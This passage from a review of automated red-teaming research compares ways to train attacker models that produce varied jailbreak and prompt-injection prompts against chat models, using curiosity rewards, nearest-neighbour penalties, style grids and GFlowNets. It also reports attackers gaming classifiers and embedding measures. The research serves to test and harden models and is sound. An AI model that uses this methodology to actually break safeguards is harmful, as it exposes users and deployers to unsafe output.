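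Some collapse remained. The paper lists ten randomly chosen successful prompts from the second experiment, five from each of two runs. All five from one run begin with "Republicans", and all five from the other begin with "Obama". Casper, Lin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for more work on it.

A simple calculation shows why a batch term can help. Return to the previous section's two approaches, which succeed 60% and 50% of the time. With success as the only reward and a weak KL penalty, the optimal distribution uses the first almost exclusively. With a batch term, an approach loses reward as it becomes more common. Suppose that two prompts have a cosine similarity of a if they use the same approach and b if they don't. Ignoring the KL penalty, the two approaches earn the same reward when the better one makes up a share

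p = 1/2 + 0.1 / (2λ(a − b))

of the prompts. If a − b is 1 and λ is 1, p is 55%. Above that share, the better approach loses more through similarity than it gains through success, so training pushes it back down. Two equally successful approaches settle at 50% each, which means that the term also counteracts early leads and the effects of chance. But if a − b is small, p reaches 100% and the term has no effect on the choice of approach.

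Mean distance has the weakness described earlier: a batch that consists of copies of two very different prompts can score well. *MJ* (2026), a method for training attackers that hold conversations, offers an optional bonus that copes better with this. It arranges the dot products of a group's embeddings in a matrix L and gives prompt i

bonusᵢ = log( det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ),

where I is the identity matrix and L₋ᵢ is L without prompt i's row and column. For embeddings of length 1, a prompt perpendicular to all the others earns ln 2, or 0.69. In the earlier example of two batches, each of the copied prompts would earn 0.22 and each of the eight different ones 0.44, whereas mean distance favours the copies.

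### Distance from everything written so far

An attacker that earns reward for variety within a batch can write the same varied batch for ever. Hong and colleagues therefore compare each new prompt with every prompt that the attacker has written during training. They call this curiosity-driven red teaming, after a family of methods that reward reinforcement learners for reaching unfamiliar states. The attacker maximises the average of

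R(y) − β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) − λ_E log π(x) + λ_S B_SelfBLEU(x) + λ_C B_cos(x),

where y is the target model's response to prompt x. The third term is an entropy bonus, and B_SelfBLEU is minus the Self-BLEU of x against the history H. The last term is

B_cos(x) = −(1/|H|) · Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summed over all x′ in H,

where φ is a separate sentence encoder. The paper prints this as a sum without the division by |H|. However, it also says that the term has the same 0-to-1 range as the toxicity reward, and *DiveR-CT* describes it as an average.

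The attackers were GPT-2 models with only 137 million parameters. When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the new terms made the prompts much more varied without reducing the number of toxic responses. Against two models that follow instructions, the terms increased both the variety of the prompts and the number of toxic responses. Hong and colleagues attribute the increase in toxic responses to better exploration.

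The ablations used the film-review task. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased embedding diversity but had no effect on word overlap. Adding the Self-BLEU term improved both measures, and all three terms together gave the highest diversity at about the same success rate. An ordinary attacker sampled at a temperature of 2.0 produced less variety than the curiosity-trained attacker did at 0.7. None of the KL weights tested matched curiosity training on both diversity and success.

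They also compared their method with a baseline that they credit to *Explore, Establish, Exploit*. They describe it as rewarding distance between the embeddings of the target model's responses, but the original rewards distance between prompts. In their examples, the baseline's attacker keeps asking nearly the same question and gets varied answers, as one would expect from a reward on responses. The comparison is good evidence that varied responses don't guarantee varied prompts, but it may not test the original method.

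The attacker trained with a curiosity reward found 196 prompts that drew responses a classifier flagged as toxic from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic output. Sixteen people found none in 100 attempts. Some of the 196 look like classifier errors. In one case, the prompt was a harmless question about being a doctor, and Llama politely replied that the user could not become one because the user was a language model. The classifier rated that reply 94% toxic. A reward for novelty favors prompts that fool the classifier in new ways as much as prompts that expose new weaknesses in the target.

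### Averages and nearest neighbours

Averaging over the history has a flaw. Suppose an attacker has written 100 prompts, of which 90 share one embedding and the other 10 share a second embedding perpendicular to the first. The table gives the scores of four possible next prompts.

| Next prompt | Average similarity to all 100 | Distance to the nearest | Average similarity to the 16 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
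| Copy from the larger group | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Copy from the smaller group | 0.10 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Midway between the groups | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Perpendicular to both | 0 | 1 | 0 |

By average similarity to earlier prompts, a copy of a prompt from the smaller group looks almost as new as a prompt unlike any before it, and much newer than a prompt midway between the groups. The copy's distance to the nearest earlier prompt is zero, so that measure correctly identifies it as a repeat.

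For embeddings of length 1, a prompt's average similarity to the history equals its dot product with the history's average embedding. The history therefore affects the reward only through that average, and the attacker can score well by moving away from it in a single direction. In the plots in *DiveR-CT*, the embeddings of curiosity-driven prompts do mostly extend in one direction.

A long history also makes the reward slow to respond to repetition. Hong and colleagues' attackers wrote 100,000 prompts in the film-review task. If an attacker then found a prompt whose embedding was perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the first copy of that prompt would have an average similarity to the history of 0.00001, and the attacker could write about 11,000 copies before the average reached 0.1. *DiveR-CT* proves that in general, after t prompts, repeating the last one lowers the reward by at most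 2/(t + 1), which approaches zero as training goes on.

The remedy in *DiveR-CT* is to average over only the k most similar earlier prompts, N_k(x):

B_near(x) = −(1/k) · Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)), summed over all x′ in N_k(x).

With k = 16, as in the paper, a repeated prompt gets the lowest possible score once the history contains 16 copies of it. Until then the penalty is partial. In the example, the copy from the smaller group still scores slightly better than the midway prompt, because its 16 nearest neighbours include six prompts from the other group. Six more copies would give it the lowest possible score.

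### Attack success as a constraint

Earlier methods try to make the target model's responses as toxic as possible. *DiveR-CT* asks only that they be toxic enough, on the grounds that a response with a score of 0.96 is hardly a better find than one with 0.83. The attacker maximises variety, V, subject to two constraints:

average toxicity T ≥ τ, and average probability of unnatural text G ≤ 0.1.

V contains B_near, a word-overlap term, a small entropy bonus and a KL penalty. The threshold τ is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 in the main experiments.

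Lagrange multipliers turn this into an ordinary training problem. Each constraint gets an adjustable weight, here λ for toxicity and μ for naturalness, and the objective becomes the average of

V + λ(T − τ) − μ(G − 0.1).

The attacker tries to increase this quantity, while the weights change to enforce the constraints. Leaving out a momentum term, each round of training works as follows:

1. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target model responds, and classifiers score both.
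2. The shortfall s is τ minus the batch's average toxicity. It is positive if the attacks are too weak.
3. The weight λ becomes λ · exp(0.2 · λ · s), up to a fixed maximum. The rule for μ has the same form.
4. The attacker learns from a weighted average of three advantages, in which variety has weight 1, toxicity λ and naturalness μ.

Suppose τ is 0.7, λ is 5 and μ stays at 1. If the average toxicity is 0.4, the shortfall is 0.3, and λ rises to 5 × e^0.3, or 6.75. Toxicity's share of the update rises from 71% to 77%, and variety's falls from 14% to 11%. If the average toxicity is instead 0.9, λ falls to 4.1 and variety's share rises to 16%. After many such batches, λ might fall to 0.5, which would raise variety's share to 40%.

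A constraint on average toxicity is close to a weighted sum of rewards, except that the weight λ adjusts automatically during training. While λ is fixed, the objective is a weighted sum, and a response with a toxicity of 0.96 still counts for more than one with 0.83. Because the threshold applies to the average, an attacker could meet a threshold of 0.7 with 70% of responses scoring 1 and 30% scoring 0.

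In practice the weight λ oscillates. It rises shortly after success falls below the threshold, and when success recovers, λ falls and training again favors variety. *DiveR-CT* suggests that these swings, which engineers usually want to avoid, are useful here because they move the attacker away from approaches it has settled on, and because the aim is to collect prompts rather than to produce a stable attacker.

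In the main experiments, the attacker and the target were both a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions. The researchers tuned the toxicity weight in curiosity-driven training to compare the methods at similar success rates. Higher scores mean more variety. The paper rescales the Vendi score, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Word-level diversity | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score |
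|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward and KL penalty only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, toxicity weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, toxicity weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, toxicity weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
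| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

Curiosity accounts for most of the improvement over the first row. DiveR-CT then increases mean distance by only 5% to 13% but the Vendi score by about 50%, as one would expect if prompts from curiosity-driven attackers vary along fewer directions.

The ablations suggest that the constraint contributed more than the nearest neighbours did. When DiveR-CT averaged over the whole history, as curiosity does, its Vendi score at 69% success was 0.117, much closer to the full method's 0.123 than to curiosity's 0.084. Nearest neighbours helped curiosity itself more, raising its score from 0.083 to 0.102, although the success rates in that comparison were 44% and 48%. Many of these scores have standard errors of about 0.01, so the exact contribution of each component is uncertain.

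If the constraint is responsible for the benefit, the benefit probably comes from the changes in λ, since a fixed λ would give much the same objective as curiosity. That fits the suggestion about oscillations.

The adjustable weight helped more clearly when the target changed. Against chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the curiosity method with its default toxicity weight of 1.0 succeeded much less often, because toxic responses were harder to get and variety dominated the reward. DiveR-CT succeeded more often and produced more varied prompts. GPT-2 models fine-tuned to refuse its prompts also resisted three sets of attacks better than models fine-tuned on prompts from the other two methods.

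*DiveR-CT* also rescored the attacks with a second toxicity classifier to check whether attackers had only learned to exploit quirks specific to the first. Compared with other methods that had similar success rates under the first classifier, its attacks succeeded more often under the second. The main text and the appendix name different models as this second classifier, so it is unclear which one produced the result.

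### Counting only successes

If the attack and novelty rewards are simply added, an attacker can receive a higher total reward for a new prompt that fails than for a successful prompt that resembles earlier ones. This happens when the novelty weight multiplied by the difference in similarity exceeds the difference in attack reward. For example, if the attack reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the two prompts' similarities to earlier prompts differ by 0.5, the failure receives the higher total at any novelty weight above 2.

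Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, compare each newly successful prompt only with a pool of earlier successes. The attacker can then retry ideas that failed before without losing reward. The penalty is

P = 2(e^(kb) − 1) + 4(e^(kc) − 1), with k = ln(11/6), or about 0.61,

where b is the prompt's Self-BLEU against the pool and c is its average cosine similarity to the pool. If both are 1, P is exactly 5. The exponential makes the penalty grow faster at high similarity, but only mildly. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 costs 1.4, and raising it from 0.5 to 1 costs another 1.9. (The printed formulas define b and c as negative numbers, which would reward copying. The text and the reported results make sense only if they are positive.)

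The penalty has the same flaw as the curiosity reward. Because c is an average over the whole pool, the penalty hardly changes when an attacker repeats a prompt from a small group.

Tan and colleagues also retrain the target model and the judge as the attacker learns. The table shows the effect of this retraining separately from the effect of the penalty. Diversity here is one minus the average of the two similarities.

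| Training | Diversity | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Without either the penalty or the loop, the attacker collapsed almost completely and succeeded nearly every time against the weaker model, but almost never against the stronger one. The penalty raised diversity by 0.15 without the loop and by 0.07 with it. The loop raised diversity by much more, between 0.43 and 0.51. The penalty's effect may be even smaller than these figures suggest, because the diversity score consists of the same two similarities that the penalty is based on.

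Another solution is to withhold the diversity reward from weak attacks. *MJ* gives its bonus only to attacks whose reward reaches a threshold. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for attackers that plan several turns of conversation. Within each GRPO group, it compares only the attacks that pass the threshold, so an attack gains nothing by differing from failed ones. Applying a threshold to each attack is stricter than DiveR-CT's constraint, which allows individual failures as long as the average is high enough.

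The table compares the six designs.

| Design | Source of embeddings | Compared with | Use of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explore, Establish, Exploit* | Target model, or an encoder if it is closed | Current batch | Reward |
| Hong and colleagues | Sentence encoder | All earlier prompts | Reward |
| *DiveR-CT* | Sentence encoder | 16 nearest earlier prompts | Goal, with success as a constraint |
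| Tan and colleagues | Sentence encoder | Earlier successes | Penalty for closeness |
| *MJ* | An encoder | Current group | Reward for successes only |
| Song and colleagues | Encoder, with the attack's goal removed | Successes in the group, and nearest earlier prompts | Reward for successes only |

### How attackers game the distance

A generator can most easily make a prompt unlike all earlier ones by writing nonsense. In their experiments on instruction-following models, Hong and colleagues therefore subtracted a classifier's estimate of the probability that a prompt is gibberish from the reward, and DiveR-CT used the same kind of estimate as a constraint. Such classifiers still allow superficial novelty. Several of the curiosity-driven prompts printed in *DiveR-CT* run words together or join long strings of them with hyphens, which changes the wording without adding a new idea. DiveR-CT's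 own prompts are more fluent, but many of them add absurd details, and five of the ten in the paper's main list of examples begin by asking for humour, satire or jokes.

That repetition points to a second problem, which a gibberish filter can't solve. Embeddings mostly reflect what a prompt is about. Song and colleagues measured this with prompts for 50 harmful goals, two lists of attack strategies and two encoders. Prompts with the same goal and the same strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing the goal lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37.

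With these numbers and λ = 1, the formula gives the shares of prompts that would use each of two approaches, one succeeding 60% of the time and the other 50%. If the approaches are different strategies for the same goal, a − b is 0.07 to 0.13, and the better strategy would make up 89% to 100% of the prompts. If they have different goals, the better one would make up only 64% to 68%. An attacker that can choose its goal will therefore tend to vary the goal and keep the more successful strategy. One that must pursue a given goal will get little reward for trying another strategy unless λ is large.

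Song and colleagues try to fix this by removing the goal from the embeddings. They fit a linear transformation after which no linear classifier can tell which goal a prompt has, then rescale the results to length 1. With vᵢ as the transformed embedding of attack i, the two distance rewards are

local = 1 − max cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), over the other successful attacks in the group, and

global = 1 − the average of cos(vᵢ, u), over the nearest earlier attacks u in a stored collection.

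Because the first formula takes a maximum, a single near-copy in the group removes the reward. The second formula discourages the attacker from reusing one template for many goals.

Their attacker, trained against Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded within ten attempts on 98.8% of the goals in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Its attacks were 2.1 times as diverse as those of the baseline with comparable success. Part of that gain may come from a separate reward for using less common strategies.

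Embeddings still reflect a prompt's wording after the goal is removed. In the prompt-injection experiments described earlier, He and colleagues found that attackers could satisfy diversity terms by rewording a few strategies. If the encoder places paraphrases slightly apart, a diversity term will reward this rewording, and no choice of neighbours or constraint can correct for differences that the encoder gets wrong.

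Using the same encoder to reward variety and to measure it can also inflate the measured variety. DiveR-CT uses the small sentence encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for both. Its researchers checked their toxicity results with a second classifier, but a similar check with a second encoder would show whether the attackers had learned to exploit the first encoder's errors.

### Setting the weights, and a reward that moves

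Hong and colleagues gave the Self-BLEU and cosine terms a weight of 1.0 and the entropy bonus a weight of 0.01. Other weights for the Self-BLEU and cosine terms did worse, probably because 1.0 matches the scale of the toxicity reward. Raising the entropy weight to 1.0 considerably reduced success. They used the same weights in every experiment but warn that the right ones may depend on the model and the task, as the later tests on Llama confirmed.

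Standardising each reward separately avoids some of this tuning. He and colleagues apply GRPO's division by the standard deviation to each reward before adding them up, so that a reward with a wide range can't dominate the others. But this also magnifies trivial differences. If all the distances in a group lie between 0.300 and 0.302, ordinary standardisation turns that tiny gap into a large one. Song and colleagues therefore never divide the distance rewards by less than 0.01.

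A reward that depends on the history of generated prompts also changes during training. A prompt that receives a large bonus in the first hour may receive almost none in the tenth, even if it works just as well. The attacker therefore has to keep changing its prompts, and may abandon a good approach because it has already used it. Rewards based on the current batch or group don't have this effect, because they depend only on the attacker's current prompts.

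Whether the movement is a problem depends on the purpose. Hong and colleagues and DiveR-CT both aim to produce a large collection of attacks, so they measure diversity over prompts from the whole of training. An attacker that wrote only one kind of prompt at a time but kept switching kinds would count as diverse by that measure, but Tava's ADR, which samples from the attacker at a single point in training, would show that it had collapsed. Anyone who plans to keep using the trained attacker needs the second kind of measurement, which the high diversity scores of the history-based methods don't provide.

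## Spreading attacks by goal and style

In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues define variety by what an attack aims at and how it works, because embedding distance can miss these differences. They add that a minimum distance between prompts is hard to set, because a high minimum throws away good attacks and a low one lets in near-copies.

Research on prompt injection gives this argument some support. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorted successful attacks into a taxonomy of 34 techniques. Its attacker, which works through the taxonomy entry by entry, covered an average of 22.9 techniques in 98 successes, compared with 20.4 for a rival called PIMiner over the same number. Measured by embeddings, however, PIMiner's attacks were as diverse as AutoPI's with one encoder and more diverse with another.

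### An archive with one attack per cell

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, do not train an attacker at all. They fill a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten attack styles, such as slang, role play and hypotheticals. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and the search repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt at random from the grid, and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
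2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, first for the kind of harm and then for the style.
3. A filter discards the new prompt if it shares too many word sequences with the original.
4. The target model answers, and a judge model compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt drew. The cell keeps the prompt with the more harmful answer.

A new prompt competes only with the prompt in its own cell, so an excellent role-play attack can't displace a mediocre one that uses slang. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the more successful approach crowds out the other. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts successful against small Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

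The grid does not guarantee variety by itself, because the search assigns each prompt to a cell before the prompt exists, and no classifier checks whether the result has the intended style. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter in step 3, the success rate against Llama 2 rose from 92% to 99%, but Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the search reused very effective prompts in many cells. Much of the difference between cells therefore depended on the filter's simple measure of word overlap.

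*OpenRT* (2026), an open-source red-teaming framework, reports that its own run of Rainbow Teaming showed almost no diversity and produced virtually identical prompts for different requests. The cause may be that implementation.

### Training attackers to fill the grid

Wang and colleagues turn the grid they use to measure coverage into a reward for trained attackers. Its risk categories come from the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and its 11 styles are Rainbow Teaming's ten plus plain requests, which makes 154 cells. At each step, an attacker receives a category c and a style s and writes a prompt x, and the target model gives a response y. The reward is the average, over possible responses, of

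P(c | x, y) · P(s | x) · r(x, y).

Here r is Llama Guard's probability that the response is unsafe. The first factor is Llama Guard's probability that the response belongs to category c, and the second is another language model's probability that the prompt has style s.

Suppose an attacker always writes the same role-play prompt, with r = 0.9 and P(c) = 0.8. If the instruction specifies role play and the style judge assigns that style a probability of 90%, the reward is 0.65. If the instruction specifies slang and the judge assigns it 2%, the reward is 0.014. An attacker that repeats itself therefore gets a low reward for most instructions.

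Wang and colleagues train four attackers and divide the styles among them. Every 400 steps, they reassign the styles, giving each attacker the ones it already uses most often. A replay memory stores good prompts separately for each cell, so that the attackers can keep learning from rare kinds of prompt. The training method is a GFlowNet, which is designed to sample prompts in proportion to their reward.

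The table gives the share of cells for which each method produced a prompt. Each number in brackets is the sum of the harm scores of the best prompt in each cell, so the maximum is 154.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (32) | 66% (53) | 46% (60) |
| Reinforcement learning on success | 58% (64) | 58% (64) | 68% (81) |
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 74% (80) | 75% (77) | 80% (101) |
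| Fine-tuning on labelled prompts only | 75% (64) | 83% (66) | 82% (101) |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% (102) | 98% (94) | 98% (130) |

The new method's gain comes mainly from filling more cells, since its average score per filled cell against Llama is about 0.69, compared with about 0.70 for the ordinary GFlowNet. Much of the benefit also seems to come from telling the attacker which cell to aim for, because fine-tuning on prompts labelled with category and style, without reinforcement learning, covered at least as many cells as the ordinary GFlowNet.

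This is only indirect evidence against embedding rewards. The ordinary GFlowNet uses embedding distance to keep near-copies out of its replay memory, but not as a reward. Wang and colleagues did not run Hong and colleagues' curiosity method because the GFlowNet had already beaten it in earlier work. They also scored every method on the grid, though only some of the methods had trained on it.

A method that trains on labels could learn to exploit the model that assigns them. To test for this, Wang and colleagues relabelled the style of every prompt with a different model, Qwen3.6-35B. The total score fell by 2% to 10% for their method and by 4% to 11% for the ordinary GFlowNet, so the attackers do not seem to have exploited the original style judge. The relabelling did not test Llama Guard, which supplied both the harm scores and the risk categories.

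The number of attackers mattered less than the labels. Against Gemma, two attackers covered 96% of the cells and eight covered 98%. Without labels, separate attackers may still help. *SEMA* (2026), which trains attackers for multi-turn conversations, finds that a single attacker settles on a fairly narrow style but different training runs produce noticeably different strategies.

### Varied goals, then varied attempts

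*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, by Alex Beutel and three colleagues at OpenAI, replaces the fixed grid with thousands of specific goals. A language model can write these goals easily because they don't have to be working attacks. Beutel and colleagues gave a model a few examples and asked for 200 more, or had it turn each attempt in an existing human red-teaming dataset into a goal.

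Each goal has a criterion for success. For example, one harmless goal for prompt injection is to make an assistant persuade the user to exercise daily, and the criterion is that the response urges daily exercise. A language model then answers yes or no to whether the target's response meets the criterion, and its probability of "yes" becomes the reward. Each goal therefore gets its own reward without a specially trained classifier.

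The attacker also receives a simple example attack for its goal, though the example usually fails. The attacker's first attempt gets a higher reward if its embedding is close to the example's. This reverses the usual embedding reward but has a similar effect, because the examples differ from one another, and so do attacks that stay near them.

Beutel and colleagues found that attackers trained this way still reused a few tactics for many goals. They therefore let the attacker make five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt, it learns whether it succeeded and must try something different. From the second attempt on, the reward includes

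R_div = 1 − max cos(s_t, s_T), over all earlier attempts t,

where s_T represents the style of the new attempt. To calculate s_T, they find the subspace spanned by the embeddings of the example attacks in the batch, which mostly reflects their goals, and subtract the part of the attempt's embedding that lies in it. As with Song and colleagues' local reward, one near-copy is enough to bring the score close to zero. (They then rescale the result within each batch.)

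### Why the rewards are multiplied

The attacker could collect one reward and neglect the others, so Beutel and colleagues multiply them:

R = R_success · R_example · R_div · R_length.

The second factor applies only to the first attempt, and the third applies only to later attempts. The following example uses hypothetical scores for three later attempts and leaves out length.

| Attempt | Success | Difference in style | Sum | Product |
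|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an attack that works | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| New, but fails | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Fairly new and fairly successful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

Adding the scores gives the attacker no reason to prefer the third attempt, while multiplying them gives that attempt almost three times the reward of either of the others. If the repeated attack's style score rose from 0.1 to 0.2, its sum would grow by 10% and its product would double. However, with multiplication, a single score near zero removes almost the whole reward, which leaves the attacker little to learn from.

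The length factor discourages the attacker from padding its attempts with arbitrary text, which would make them look more varied by changing the embedding but not the attack. Beutel and colleagues reduce the reward gradually for attacks between 100 and 200 units long, and by about half for anything longer. They keep the factor above 0.5 because brevity matters less than the other aims.

### Results, and the goals that attackers ignored

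The main experiments trained attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. For jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce unsafe text, the table averages results over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. OpenAI's moderation classifier labeled responses as safe or unsafe, and the last column shows how often unsafe responses also met the goal's criterion.

| Attacker | Mean embedding distance | Distance in style | Unsafe response | Goal met |
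|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | not given |
| Success reward only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Goal and example rewards | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Several attempts, whole embedding | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| Several attempts, style only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The full method achieved more than twice the curiosity attacker's distance in style. Its average success rate was also higher, but that difference is uncertain because the curiosity attacker's success varied so much between runs. The curiosity attacker's prompts looked fairly uniform to human readers despite their seemingly high diversity scores, which supports the criticism of embedding distance.

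The last column shows that the attackers mostly ignored their goals, which is a serious weakness. The reward design probably explains this. For jailbreaks, R_success was the average of the moderation score and the goal score, so an attack with a moderation score of 0.9 and a goal score of 0 still earned 0.45. If Beutel and colleagues had multiplied these two scores, as they did with the other rewards, the attack would have earned 0. In a further test with one run per setting, the goal reward alone performed much like training on success only, while the example reward clearly increased diversity.

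Prompt injection is a better test of the idea because the goal's criterion was the only measure of success there. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time, the attacker with goal and example rewards 32%, and the full method 35%. Mean distance after training was 0.20 to 0.21, close to the untrained attacker's 0.23. Distance in style was 0.56 with goal and example rewards and 0.62 with the full method, but this difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

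All these distances compare attacks on different goals at the same attempt number, so they do not directly measure how much the ten attempts at one goal differ. The printed examples suggest that the full method varies its attacks across those attempts, while the attacker trained without repeated attempts changes its attacks little.

### Failures outside the categories

A grid can reveal only the kinds of failure that its designers thought of. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance and suggest that future systems discover categories automatically. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by the compatibility of their text instead of using a grid. But prompts with different text may still use the same tactic, which was the original problem.

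Beutel and colleagues' style reward needs no list of styles, but their goals still have to come from a language model or an existing dataset. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind red-teams Gemini 4 with a system that is rewarded for finding new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings. DeepMind has not published the categories it uses, so outsiders can't compare the system's coverage with that of other systems.

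A second risk is that an attacker may learn to exploit the model that assigns the labels. Adding a little slang to a standard template might be enough to change its style label. Samvelyan and colleagues saw a related problem when they replaced their judge, which compares two responses, with Llama Guard's numerical score. The success rate rose according to Llama Guard but fell according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search had found prompts that exploited Llama Guard's scoring. In their cybersecurity tests, automatic judges classified every prompt in the grid as a success, while human experts put the rate at 80% to 94%.

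### Collapse within a category

An attacker can repeat itself within a cell even when the labels are accurate. Wang and colleagues' reward doesn't compare prompts with one another, so an attacker that memorised one good prompt for each cell could earn a high reward every time. Their coverage score would not reveal this, because it counts one prompt per cell. Wallace and colleagues set a stricter standard for OpenAI's attackers, which should produce diverse types of attack "even for the same goal or environment."

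An experiment in *Rainbow Teaming* shows that a full grid can leave out many effective attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 to refuse the prompts from 12 completed grids, which cut the success rate of prompts from three other grids from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the prompts in the new grid worked. The categories had not changed, so many cells contained attacks that the earlier prompts had not prepared the model for.

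Assigning goals does not solve the problem either. Tava's attackers had to pursue a given behaviour with every prompt, but their attacks on each behaviour still grew much more alike. The narrowing was milder in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), where the best of the trained attackers produced successful attacks on the same goal that were only slightly less diverse than those of an untrained Qwen3-8B. The more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more diverse attacks.

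## Sampling attacks in proportion to reward and retraining the target model

Most of the trained attackers in the last two sections maximise a reward with added terms for distance, style or coverage. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) take the view that such terms only treat a symptom, and that if an attacker's job is to find many attacks, its training should aim for a broad distribution from the start. They train attackers as GFlowNets (generative flow networks), which aim to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward.

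### Maximising and sampling

Suppose only two attacks work against a target model. Its responses to them score 0.9 and 0.8 for toxicity, and the reference model writes both equally often. An attacker that maximises the average score writes only the first attack. An attacker that samples in proportion to the score writes the first 53% of the time and the second 47%.

The reward that Lee and colleagues use has two more settings:

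R(x) = exp(T(x)/β) · π_ref(x)^(1/γ),

where T(x) is the average logarithm of the toxicity score over the target model's responses to prompt x. The second factor keeps prompts close to natural language, and β and γ control how sharply each factor separates good prompts from slightly worse ones. Sampling in proportion to the toxicity score is the case where β is 1.

| What the attacker aims for | Attack scoring 0.9 | Attack scoring 0.8 |
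|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional to R, β = 1 | 53% | 47% |
| Proportional to R, β = 0.1 | 76% | 24% |
| Proportional to R, β = 0.01 | 99.999% | 0.001% |

Sampling in proportion to a reward doesn't automatically produce a broad range of attacks. When γ is 1, the formula matches the one for the optimal distribution of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, with T as the reward. Lee and colleagues note that, for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards randomness as well as success. A GFlowNet with a very small β is trained toward the same narrow output as an ordinary attacker with a very weak KL penalty. Any advantage of the GFlowNet must come from a larger β or from the way it learns.

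### The trajectory-balance loss

To turn rewards into probabilities, one has to divide them by their total, Z, which is called the normalising constant. In the example with β = 1, Z is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. For a real attacker Z is a sum over every possible prompt, which nobody can compute, so the trajectory-balance loss treats it as one more number to learn:

loss(x) = (log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))².

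The loss is zero for every prompt only if π(x) = R(x)/Z. Suppose the attacker currently writes the first attack 90% of the time and the second 10%. With Z at 1.7, the expression in brackets is +0.53 for the first attack and −1.55 for the second, so training makes the first less likely and the second more likely. Under plain reward maximisation, the average score would be 0.89, giving the first attack an advantage of +0.01 and the second −0.09. Training would then make the first attack more likely and the second less likely.

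The trajectory-balance loss also works on prompts that the current attacker did not write. Lee and colleagues take about half of their training prompts from a replay buffer, a store of earlier prompts, and sample many of the rest at temperatures between 0.5 and 2. Using these prompts probably matters more than the choice of loss, because averaged over the attacker's own samples, the loss's gradient points in the same direction as that of the KL-penalised objective with the same β. A replay buffer can keep an attack in the training data after the attacker has almost stopped writing it.

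### Why Lee and colleagues added a second phase

The experiments used five target models: GPT-2, Dolly 7B, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, ended up writing a single prompt. An attacker with Hong and colleagues' curiosity terms found effective prompts for GPT-2 and Dolly, but they were less varied than the GFlowNet's. It found no effective prompts for Gemma or Llama 2.

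That total failure may be due to tuning as well as to curiosity rewards. Hong and colleagues' own attacker found prompts that worked on the same Llama 2 chat model, and the default curiosity weights also did badly in *DiveR-CT*'s tests on Llama models.

The GFlowNet was both varied and effective against GPT-2 and Dolly, but its success rate dropped sharply against the same three safety-trained targets, where few prompts earn much reward. Lee and colleagues also found β and γ hard to balance. They give three grammatical prompts with nearly the same toxicity score, whose log-probabilities under the reference model are −83, −88 and −26. With γ at 1, the attacker should write the third more than 10^24 times as often as the first. Reducing β gives toxicity more weight, but then the attacker tends to find odd text that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic.

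Their remedy is a second phase, which they call smoothing. They collect every prompt from the first phase that passes thresholds for toxicity and naturalness. Then they go back to the original attacker and fine-tune it to imitate these prompts, weighting them all equally. This takes about two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first phase.

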